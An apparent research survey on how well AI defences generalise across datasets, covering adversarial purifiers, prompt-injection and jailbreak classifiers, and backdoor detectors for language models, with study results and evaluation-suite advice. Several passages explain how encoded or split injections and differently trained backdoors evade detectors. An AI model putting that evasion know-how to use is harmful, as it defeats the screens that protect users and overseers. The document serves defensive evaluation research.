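In the DiffPure results, the wrong purifier left clean accuracy almost unchanged, while the right one lowered it by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. This is odd, because the wrong purifier should distort images more. Perhaps Chen and Lu added less noise in the runs with the wrong purifier, which would leave clean images intact but also remove less of the adversarial perturbation. If so, the lower noise would explain part of the loss of robustness.

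All four of DiffPure's results with the wrong purifier are also multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be in a test on 200 images. If Chen and Lu did use 200, each robust accuracy is uncertain by six or seven points either way. The 20-point falls are too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is unreliable.

DISCO and MAEP lost less than 8 points, and DISCO did slightly better on CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-100. Both learn to turn adversarial images back into the originals, which may depend less on what the pictures show. With changes of up to 4/255, MAEP, Chen and Lu's own method, had a robust accuracy of 70.6% on ImageNet after training on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.9% after training on ImageNet itself.

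### How weak attacks can look like generalisation

Two of the purifiers had higher robust accuracy than clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is impossible under the usual definition, because leaving an image unchanged is one of the permitted changes, so an image that the model gets wrong without an attack can't count as robust. Chen and Lu suggest that these purifiers are better at restoring altered images than at leaving clean ones alone. That may be true, but then an attacker would sometimes do better by not attacking. These figures measure how well a purifier stops one attack that wasn't aimed at it, and they could be far above its true robust accuracy.

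Testing on more datasets doesn't correct this kind of error. If a defence only makes the gradient unreliable, like those that Athalye and colleagues broke, an attack that needs the gradient will fail on almost every image in every dataset. Robust accuracy will then be just below clean accuracy, and the defence will seem to generalise perfectly. A real defence tested with a strong attack might get 74% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100, like the best models on *RobustBench*, and seem to generalise less well.

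In 2019, after many defences had failed in this way, Carlini and co-authors published a checklist for evaluating them, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its main advice is to use adaptive attacks, but it also recommends simple checks that can expose a broken attack. An attack that takes many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do better than one who can't. Success should also rise as the permitted change grows, and reach 100% when there is no limit, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture.

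AutoAttack made some of this routine, but a fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse modifies a network after training, and it seems to add 1.6 points here, since the unmodified network with the same architecture gets 73.7%. But Croce and colleagues give the MeanSparse model only 73.1%, probably because their tables use the lowest figure from any known attack. That is 0.6 points below the unmodified network. In the same tables, the MeanSparse models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also score slightly below unmodified networks with the same architectures.

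Chen and Lu's comparison still shows that a purifier can depend on its training data, since a defence that fails against a weak attack would also fail against a stronger one. The successes are less informative, and testing whether MAEP trained on CIFAR-10 protects ImageNet models would require attacking the purifier and the classifier together.

### Robust encoders tested on many datasets

Work on CLIP is the clearest exception to narrow testing. Because a CLIP model can classify images using any list of class names, researchers can test one image encoder on any dataset without retraining it for each one. They usually make the encoder robust by fine-tuning it on adversarial versions of ImageNet images, then test it on other datasets.

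One way to do this, called TeCoA, trains the encoder to match each adversarial image to the name of its correct class. Another, FARE, finds the change to each image that moves the encoder's output furthest from its output for the original, then trains the encoder, without using class names, to bring the two outputs back together.

Recent papers test such encoders much more widely than most defence papers do:

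| Paper | Datasets used for testing |
|---|---|
| *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) | 13, with 1,000 random images from each |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) | 16, including satellite and medical images |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) | 14, plus four variants of ImageNet |
| *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) | ImageNet and 14 others |

The method in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* improved on FARE by an average of 6.4% in robustness and 2.5% in clean accuracy. Standard CLIP has little robustness, so adversarial training on ImageNet alone evidently gives some protection on other datasets. This is a harder test than rerunning adversarial training on each dataset, because the encoder stays the same.

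However, the comparison with FARE used changes of only 1/255, an eighth of the *RobustBench* limit for CIFAR-10. The paper also reports gains over earlier methods for larger changes, but those tests used encoders fine-tuned against changes of the same size. An average over 15 datasets can also hide poor results on one of them. Some of the datasets are also fairly similar to ImageNet. For example, ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so pet photographs are a much milder test than satellite images or microscope slides.

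The wider set of datasets is also becoming standard. Of the 14 main datasets in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, 13 also appear in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. Researchers could end up overfitting their methods to this set, as others may have done with CIFAR-10, though it is much harder to overfit to 13 varied datasets by accident than to one.

Testing on many datasets also doesn't replace testing against many attacks, as Huang and colleagues' success with patches against robust CLIP encoders makes clear.

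## Do defences for language models have the same problem?

Yes, and the evidence for classifiers that screen prompts is more direct than most of the evidence about images. These classifiers are almost perfect on new prompts from their training datasets but make many more mistakes on prompts from other datasets. Researchers have tested backdoor defences for language models less thoroughly, but good results in one setting often don't hold in another.

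### Classifiers that screen prompts

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for a poison recipe as a scene between two characters. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into a model's input to override those of the user or the application's developer. The injection is *indirect* if the instructions are in outside material, such as an email that an assistant has to summarise. One defence is a classifier that labels each prompt malicious or benign.

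Some of these classifiers take the text as input. Others, called *probes*, use the language model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce while processing the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient learned in training and adds up the results to get a score.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on activations from four language models in three families (Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The prompts came from 18 public datasets and numbered about 105,000, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a secret password, and plain requests for harmful information. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, but the main finding is as unfavourable to Fomin's own classifiers as to anyone else's.

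### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test such classifiers by *cross-validation*. They shuffle all the prompts together, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for testing. The classifier is tested on prompts it wasn't trained on, but its training data normally includes other prompts from the same datasets.

A *leave-one-dataset-out test* instead removes one dataset completely. The result for dataset Dᵢ is

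LODOᵢ = metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy or any other measure. Anyone who installs a ready-made prompt classifier is reusing a trained component on prompts from a new source, so this test is closer to real use. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out in turn.

The main measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

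| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap reported by Fomin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The last gap should be about 16.9 points, going by the two AUCs beside it.)

The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the probe ranks a benign prompt above a malicious one 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as often. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did no better than the 8B version, with an AUC of 0.910 on left-out datasets.

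The AUC may exaggerate the problem somewhat. It pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. On the other hand, some of the benign datasets share prompts, so a left-out dataset was not always completely new. Accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on pooling, also fell. This table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B for the six datasets that come with their own test prompts.

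| Dataset | Accuracy, other prompts from it in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Half the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so 69.1% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The Enron emails are all harmless, so a probe trained without them would flag about one ordinary email in six as an attack.

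It is hard to predict which datasets will have low detection rates. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other when Fomin left them out of training. Results on one language model also don't reliably predict results on another. For InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the detection rate was 98.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and zero on Qwen-3.5-2B.

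### Learning which dataset a prompt comes from

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. A classifier that identifies which of those 11 datasets a prompt comes from can therefore label it correctly. For instance, every Mosscap prompt is an attack and begins with the same instructions about guarding the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe could classify them all correctly by detecting those instructions, without learning anything about attempts to steal passwords.

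The information needed for this is easy to find in the activations. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time using one representation of the activations and 89.1% using the raw numbers. Datasets with only one kind of prompt are not the whole explanation, however. On five of the six mixed datasets, the average gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test was still 12.5 points. (The sixth is 95% malicious.)

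To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If a probe trained on all the datasets gives feature j the coefficient wⱼ, and a probe trained without dataset i gives it wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, the feature's *coefficient retention* is

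rⱼ = minimum over i of ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when all the datasets are included. Removing Mosscap lowers it to 0.1, while removing any other dataset leaves it between 1.8 and 2.1. The feature's retention is 0.05, so nearly all of its apparent value as a sign of an attack came from Mosscap. A negative retention would mean that the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse.

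Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the Llama share falls from 28% to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with one of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so someone who checked only when features were active would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

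Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how much each changed the overall result on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 points |
| Training the classifier so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
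| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last remedy improved accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but cut accuracy on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing 16 random directions instead made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help identify attacks, which would make sense if certain attacks tend to come in certain formats. Fomin did only moderate tuning, so a better-tuned version of one of these remedies might still work.

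The shortcuts are well established, but how much they contribute to the gap is not. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for their loss. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

A classifier that does well on new datasets could still fail against an adaptive attacker, so that needs a separate test.

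### Leaving out a kind of attack

A second study, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026), withheld kinds of attack instead of datasets. Akhi fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic prompts, and its accuracy was 100.0% on a random tenth of the prompts held out from training. When Akhi left three kinds of attack out of training, accuracy was 75.5% on a test set in which those attacks made up about 40% of the prompts. Labelling every prompt in that set malicious would have given an accuracy of 66.0%.

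The perfect score means little, because Akhi built the prompts from templates and 70.1% of those in the random test shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The 75.5% combines results for three kinds of attack, which were not equally hard. The classifier caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into pieces, but only 18.2% of those that disguised it, for example by encoding it or writing it backwards. Disguised attacks account for about nine tenths of the misses. The classifier caught every attack of the familiar kinds even though their wording was new, so the unfamiliar form must have caused the misses.

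Adding examples of the missing attacks to the training data raises accuracy, but it can also make the classifier flag harmless prompts that resemble them. With just 24 disguised or split attacks added, accuracy on the remaining ones and the benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Akhi also wrote harmless prompts in similar forms, and the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier correctly passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had learned that encoded text is malicious, because every encoded example in its training data was an attack.

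Published detectors were just as uneven. One from the company deepset caught 98.3% of injections in its own test set with no false alarms, but flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts in Akhi's. ProtectAI's second detector got the best overall score on Akhi's test, at 93.6%, and caught 78.9% of the indirect injections. It caught only 8.0% of indirect injections when Fomin tested it on other datasets, so detection rates for indirect injection evidently depend heavily on the dataset.

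### Backdoor detectors and how hard the attacker trains

Backdoors in language models work much as they do in image classifiers, but the trigger is a word, phrase or topic. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes two complications. Text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words), so methods that adjust pixels smoothly need adapting. Attackers also have more opportunities to poison a language model because its training has several stages.

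*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors that had done well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does for images. The third, a *meta classifier*, learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones using summary statistics of their weights, such as the average and maximum in each layer. On 140 models from an existing TrojAI benchmark, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and the meta classifier each caught 69%.

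The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, varying only how intensively they trained it on the poisoned data.

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (the usual choice) | 3% | 0.00001 | attack success reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | attack success reaches 70% |

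Two datasets, three types of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. That is not overwhelming evidence, since chance alone would produce at least 12 out of 18 about 12% of the time. But some detection rates fell drastically, with the meta classifier's dropping from 100% to 0% on a hate-speech dataset.

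Aggressive training seems to make the model respond only to the exact trigger, so a search that starts elsewhere has no gradient to follow. It also changes the weights far more than usual, so the model falls outside the range of examples the meta classifier learned from. After conservative training, even the true trigger produces the target label less confidently, so a detector that finds the trigger may not recognise it as a backdoor. A meta classifier trained on models from all three regimes might do better, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but an attacker could then look for another regime that evades it.

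Detection also depended on the dataset. PICCOLO had the best detection rate on the TrojAI models, which classify the sentiment of a text. But on SST-2, a set of film reviews that also tests sentiment, it detected almost none of the backdoors, even with moderate training. These results all come from one small model that sorts text into two classes, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

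### Backdoor defences across tasks and model families

Researchers have also tested attacks on chatbots more widely than defences. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on a range of language models, but tested defences only on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives average attack success rates for six of the defences on two tasks. In one, the trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests, and in the other it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

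| Defence | ASR, refusal | ASR, jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Quantisation | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model samples its words | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW (trains for consistency between layers) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen (corrects the output during generation) | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The paper's table of defences gives 96.1% as the undefended rate for jailbreaking. That seems to be a copying error, because all five figures behind it match the results for a different task, misclassifying sentiment. The 84.2% used here comes from the paper's table of attacks. The defences look less effective against this lower rate, with five of the six having practically no effect on jailbreaking.

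CleanGen's 42.2% is better than it looks, because the same model complied with 26.3% of the harmful requests containing a trigger before anyone had planted a backdoor. Even perfect removal would therefore probably not bring the rate near zero. CROW is the clearest failure to generalise, because the two tasks used the same model and attacks and differed only in the behaviour the attacker wanted. Defences that retrain the model may have done so badly here because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

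*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) still used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, for its main experiments and describes it as a common choice in earlier work on attacks and defences. It may be becoming a default test model for language, much as CIFAR-10 is a default dataset for images. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoBackdoor* that existing defences often failed on new open-ended tasks across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

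Several papers from 2026 test more widely. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses six models from three families and ensures that no two backdoors with different behaviours share both a trigger and an attack method. This prevents a detector from succeeding just because all the backdoors were made the same way.

*ToxScreen* (2026) also covers six models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its search for single-token triggers ranked the true trigger first in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Triggers based on meaning were harder to identify exactly. When the planted trigger was the phrase "Joe Biden", the names of other US presidents also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, so the search could identify the category but not the phrase. Finding the category is still enough to tell a defender that something is wrong.

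Other methods depend more on the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that tries to reveal the trigger by repeatedly feeding a model's output back in as its next input. The trigger appeared in 7.0% of rounds with Qwen-3, 4.3% with Mistral and 2.2% with Granite-4.0, but never in 200 rounds with Gemma-3. Sending the same prompt each time worked slightly better than the loop on Mistral and found nothing on the other models. One appearance might be enough to flag a backdoor, so the failure on Gemma-3 matters more than the low rates on the other models. The models also differ in size, so model family may not be the cause of the differences.

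At least one defence is an encouraging counter-example. *Critical-CoT* (2026) trains a model to detect when a backdoor has tampered with its step-by-step reasoning. Models trained on one type of problem still reliably detected attacks on another, even though the tampering was different. In arithmetic, the backdoor multiplied the right answer by a random number, and in multiple-choice questions it moved the answer on by one letter. The defence may have carried over because both attacks add a step that doesn't belong in the reasoning.

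### What attack benchmarks cover

A defence for a language model can also look general because the standard benchmarks contain only some kinds of attack. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks extracted attacks from 932 papers, sorted them into 507 types, and arranged the types in a grid of four aims and six techniques. They left out attacks on training, including backdoors.

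Each cell in the table shows the number of attack types. An asterisk marks cells covered, at least partly, by one of three main benchmarks: HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo.

| Aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
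| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, and adding three more well-known benchmarks covers no new ones. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' table, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two. Iyer and colleagues also list no attack types for one of the shared cells, extracting information by indirect injection, although both benchmarks test it.

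The 25% figure understates coverage because it gives a cell with one attack type the same weight as a cell with 125. The covered cells contain about 80% of the attack types, but that figure overstates coverage because it reflects what researchers have studied rather than which attacks do the most harm. The clearest gap is the bottom row, attacks that disrupt a service, which none of the benchmarks tests. One published attack of this kind made a model produce 46 times as many tokens as normal, which raises the cost of running it.

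### Judging whether an attack worked

An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, called a *judge*. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran ten attacks on 25 models and compared two widely used judges on the resulting 5,269,564 responses.

One judge was consistently stricter, but the size of the disagreement varied, by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 between models. A constant gap would do little harm, because it would lower every model's attack success rate by a similar amount. A defence can change the style of a model's answers so much that they no longer resemble the judge's training data. Its measured success may then partly reflect the judge's mistakes, and two papers that use different judges could rank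 the same defences differently.

In one comparison of two models, both now old, most of the apparent difference in safety disappeared when humans did the grading. On 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 as safe 87.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. Human graders rated them safe 92% and 90% of the time, a difference well within the range of chance.

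Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Most collections of harmful prompts contain between 100 and 500, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 42% and 58%. Software details also affect the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran a standard attack on Llama 2 without allowing for an invisible space that the model puts at the start of each answer, the attack succeeded 63% of the time instead of 91%. A defence tested against this faulty version would have looked much stronger than it was.

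The same paper gives an example of a defence that works better against attacks similar to the one used to develop it. R2D2 trains a model against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that will make the model begin its answer with a set phrase such as "Sure, here is". The defence holds up fairly well against GCG and other attacks that aim for a set phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary words.

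## What would a broader evaluation suite have to show?

A suite is a shared collection of datasets, networks and attacks, with code that lets researchers test many defences in the same way. Published defences often failed when other people reran them. To catch such failures earlier, a suite would have to test each defence on datasets and networks its developers had not seen, without letting them adjust it afterwards. It would also have to include clean models, repeat runs and report running times. Several backdoor suites already do some of this.

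### What the existing suites cover

In *TROJANZOO* (2020), Pang, Zhang and colleagues presented an open-source platform with 12 backdoor attacks and 15 defences, and compared 8 of the attacks with 12 of the defences. They measured more than many later studies do, including running time and how much the defences reduced the accuracy of clean models. They also trained ten backdoored models for each setting. But their three networks were all convolutional, and their version of ImageNet had 10 classes instead of 1,000. Yu and co-authors (2024) add that TrojanZoo is hard to extend to other kinds of data.

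The first version of *BackdoorBench*, from 2022, has 8 attacks, 9 defences, four datasets, five convolutional networks and five poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues ran every combination, as well as every attack with no defence, making 8,000 evaluations. The 2024 version has 20 attacks and 32 defences and includes a vision transformer, but its main comparison uses only 12 attacks and 16 defences. Running every combination of these across four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates would give 15,360 pairs of attack and defence, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492. Some of the missing quarter may be impossible to run, because three of the defences rely on batch normalisation, which the transformer lacks.

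No image in *BackdoorBench* is larger than 64 × 64 pixels. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to reproduce, often because they had too many adjustable parts. Excluding them is sensible for a code library, but it may make defences as a whole look more reliable than they are. Wu and colleagues published an expanded journal version in August 2025, and their website has a leaderboard and backdoored models to download.

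The largest suite came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 collections totalling 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The models include image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and agents that move around simulated worlds. For each collection, the organisers released some models for training and kept others secret. Competing teams submitted their software as a sealed package, and NIST ran it on its own machines with no internet access.

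The TrojAI programme, which has now ended, concentrated on finished models, so it provides little evidence about defences that act before or during training. None of its language models had more than 9 billion parameters, and it did not cover audio, reasoning models or AI agents.

| Suite | Attacks and defences compared | Networks | Withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo, 2020 | 8 and 12 | 3 convolutional | no |
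| BackdoorBench, 2022 | 8 and 9 | 5 convolutional | no |
| BackdoorBench, 2024 | 12 and 16 | 3 convolutional, 1 transformer | no |
| TrojAI, 2020–2024 | varied by collection | many kinds | yes |

*BackdoorLLM*, from Li and colleagues, is a similar suite for language models, but its defence tests cover only one of its six architectures.

### Datasets and networks that developers have not seen

When everything in a suite is public, developers can keep adjusting a defence until it does well on that suite. TrojAI exposed this problem by also testing detectors on secret models. In a February 2021 image classification round, one team submitted three detectors that did very well on the public training models but poorly on the secret ones. The team's next detector did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones, and it met the round's target.

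The organisers also checked whether teams were learning about the secret test models by submitting repeatedly. They kept a second secret group, the holdout models, and ran only the best detectors on it during the round. In the examples that Reese and colleagues give, detectors did about as well on the holdout models as on the test models, so teams don't seem to have learned much about the test models from repeated submissions.

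However, the secret models in a round came from the same collection as the training models. Detectors did much worse when the organisers ran them on models from other rounds. One team's detectors from December 2020 worked well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, even though all three rounds involved image classification.

Results on later rounds are a better guide than results on earlier ones to how a detector will do on something new. Reese and colleagues count it as a success that another team's detectors worked on more of the rounds as the programme went on. That team's February 2021 detectors did well on the models from August 2020 and fairly well on those from December, but the organisers had already released training models from both earlier rounds, so the team could have learned from them. None of the team's December detectors did well on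 the February models, which did not yet exist when the team built those detectors.

A suite should therefore withhold whole datasets and architectures, as Fomin did with datasets of prompts. Abad and colleagues do not include this among their eleven recommendations for testing backdoor defences. They recommend tuning and validating defences on several datasets, which should produce better defences. But if developers tune on every dataset in a suite, none is left for a fair test.

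Withholding data works only if the developers also fix the *hyperparameters*, the numbers they choose by hand, such as a threshold or a learning rate. TrojAI's sealed packages enforced this. Reese and colleagues point out that if teams had tested the secret models themselves, people could have intervened and even solved the problem by hand. A defence could still vary its hyperparameters if it included a rule for choosing them, as UNIT does, provided the rule doesn't use the attack success rate (ASR), which a real defender can't measure.

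Comparisons with older defences must also be fair. Abad and colleagues advise researchers to use default hyperparameters for every method or to put the same effort into tuning each one.

TrojAI's official tests also required software that could retrain itself on a new population of models. A suite can use this to test a detector on a new architecture both before and after retraining. If the detector fails before retraining but works afterwards, the method still works, but the original trained component doesn't transfer to the new architecture.

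### Attacks that differ from one another

Abad and colleagues recommend varied datasets, networks and attacks over a larger number of similar ones. They suggest comparing attacks by where the backdoor is hard to detect. WaNet's warping is hard to see in the image but leaves a clear mark on the network's features. Adap-Blend is easier to see in the image but hard to detect in the features. Grond is hard to detect in the image, the features and the network's weights. Testing a defence against these three attacks would probably reveal more than testing it against ten that differ only in the coloured square they use as a trigger.

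A broader suite should still include old attacks. On all four datasets in the 2024 version of *BackdoorBench*, most defences did poorly against Blended, an attack from 2017.

The suite should also vary the strength of the attack. For one TrojAI collection of language models, the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams built detectors that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly in the official test. The organisers later tried these detectors on 12 rejected models with weaker backdoors, and the worst one did no better than guessing. But in an earlier collection of question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the official results, because the entry rule had excluded weak backdoors from both tests.

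Reese and colleagues also report that many detectors worked well across different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to how the attacker had trained the model, for instance to the learning rate. This seems to contradict the evidence that defences depend on architecture and dataset, probably because the detectors were trained on models from the same round, which had the same architectures. The sensitivity is a good reason to vary the attacker's training as well, which few image studies do.

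A suite must also show how each attack performs with no defence. Pang and colleagues tried a faint 7 × 7 trigger on their ten-class version of ImageNet, and six of their seven attacks had an ASR between 11% and 12%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so even a defence that did nothing would seem to work.

Each adaptive attack has to be designed for a particular defence, so a fixed list can't include them. Pang and colleagues found that most of the defences in TrojanZoo failed against such attacks, though combining defences of different kinds helped. Fine-pruning, for example, stopped most of the ordinary attacks but not IMC, which adjusts the trigger and the whole network together and so doesn't depend on a few idle neurons. Abad and colleagues recommend testing against both simple and adaptive attacks. A suite could keep accepting new adaptive attacks, as *RobustBench* does for adversarial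 examples, and lower a defence's score whenever somebody finds a stronger one.

### Clean models, repeated runs and running time

Most models that people download presumably have no backdoor, so the harm a defence does to clean models may matter more than its success against attacks. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with unpoisoned data, five defences left clean accuracy below 45%, compared with about 75% for undefended models. One of them, AIBD, left it at 3.6%. Pang and colleagues found that adversarial training, used as a backdoor defence, lowered a clean CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points, while fine-pruning lowered it by only 0.1. Abad and colleagues recommend always reporting a defence's effect on clean models, which most papers omit.

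For detectors, the equivalent figure is the rate of false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the models it flags have a backdoor. If only 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, the detector catches 95 of them but flags 495 clean models, so 16% of the models it flags have a backdoor. False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. Some clean models learn misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and the resulting weaknesses look like backdoors.

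Repeated runs are necessary because the ASR after a defence can vary a lot by chance, and Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well as the average. Running a defence ten times on one backdoored model captures the randomness of the defence but not that of the attack. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack's success often fluctuates because the attacker picks the images to poison at random, and they found that how they are picked matters most at low poisoning rates. Each repeat should therefore start with newly poisoned data and a newly trained model, as in TrojanZoo.

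If the ASR has a standard deviation of 15 points between models, the average of ten models has a standard error of 4.7 points. That is precise enough to tell a good defence from a poor one, but not to rank two good ones. The average can also hide a complete failure on one model. A defence that leaves an ASR of 0% on nine models and 100% on the tenth has the same 10% average as one that leaves 10% on every model.

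A defence can work and still be too slow to use. Pang and colleagues report 0.18 seconds per input for STRIP, which screens inputs, and 24 seconds per input for a method that cleans them by projecting them onto a simpler space. At 24 seconds each, 10,000 images would take almost three days, although Pang and colleagues call the running times of most defences marginal. Repairing a model is less urgent, and even the slowest method in their table, adversarial training, took under five hours. Abad and colleagues recommend comparing a defence's running time with that of the undefended system on the same hardware, both with and without a backdoor, because some defences take longer on clean models.

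### Scores that hide failures

Suites usually rank defences by a single number. Abad and colleagues measure consistency across datasets with the *mean absolute difference score* (MADS). If a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on one dataset, 30% on another and 85% on a third, the mean is 40%. The three results differ from the mean by 35, 10 and 45 points, so the MADS is 90 / 3, or 30. A useless defence that leaves an ASR of 95% on every dataset would get a perfect score of 0.

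| Invented defence | ASR on three datasets | Mean ASR | MADS | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 5%, 30%, 85% | 40% | 30 | 85% |
| Useless | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 | 95% |
| Mediocre | 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Mediocre, then improved on one dataset | 0%, 30%, 30% | 20% | 13.3 | 30% |

The last two rows also show that improving a defence on one dataset, without changing its results on the others, makes its MADS worse. Readers therefore need the ASRs and the clean accuracy beside the score. The highest ASR is probably more useful than MADS to a defender, who wants to know how badly the defence could fail.

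TrojAI used a score called *fidelity* for repaired models:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × A_after / A_before,

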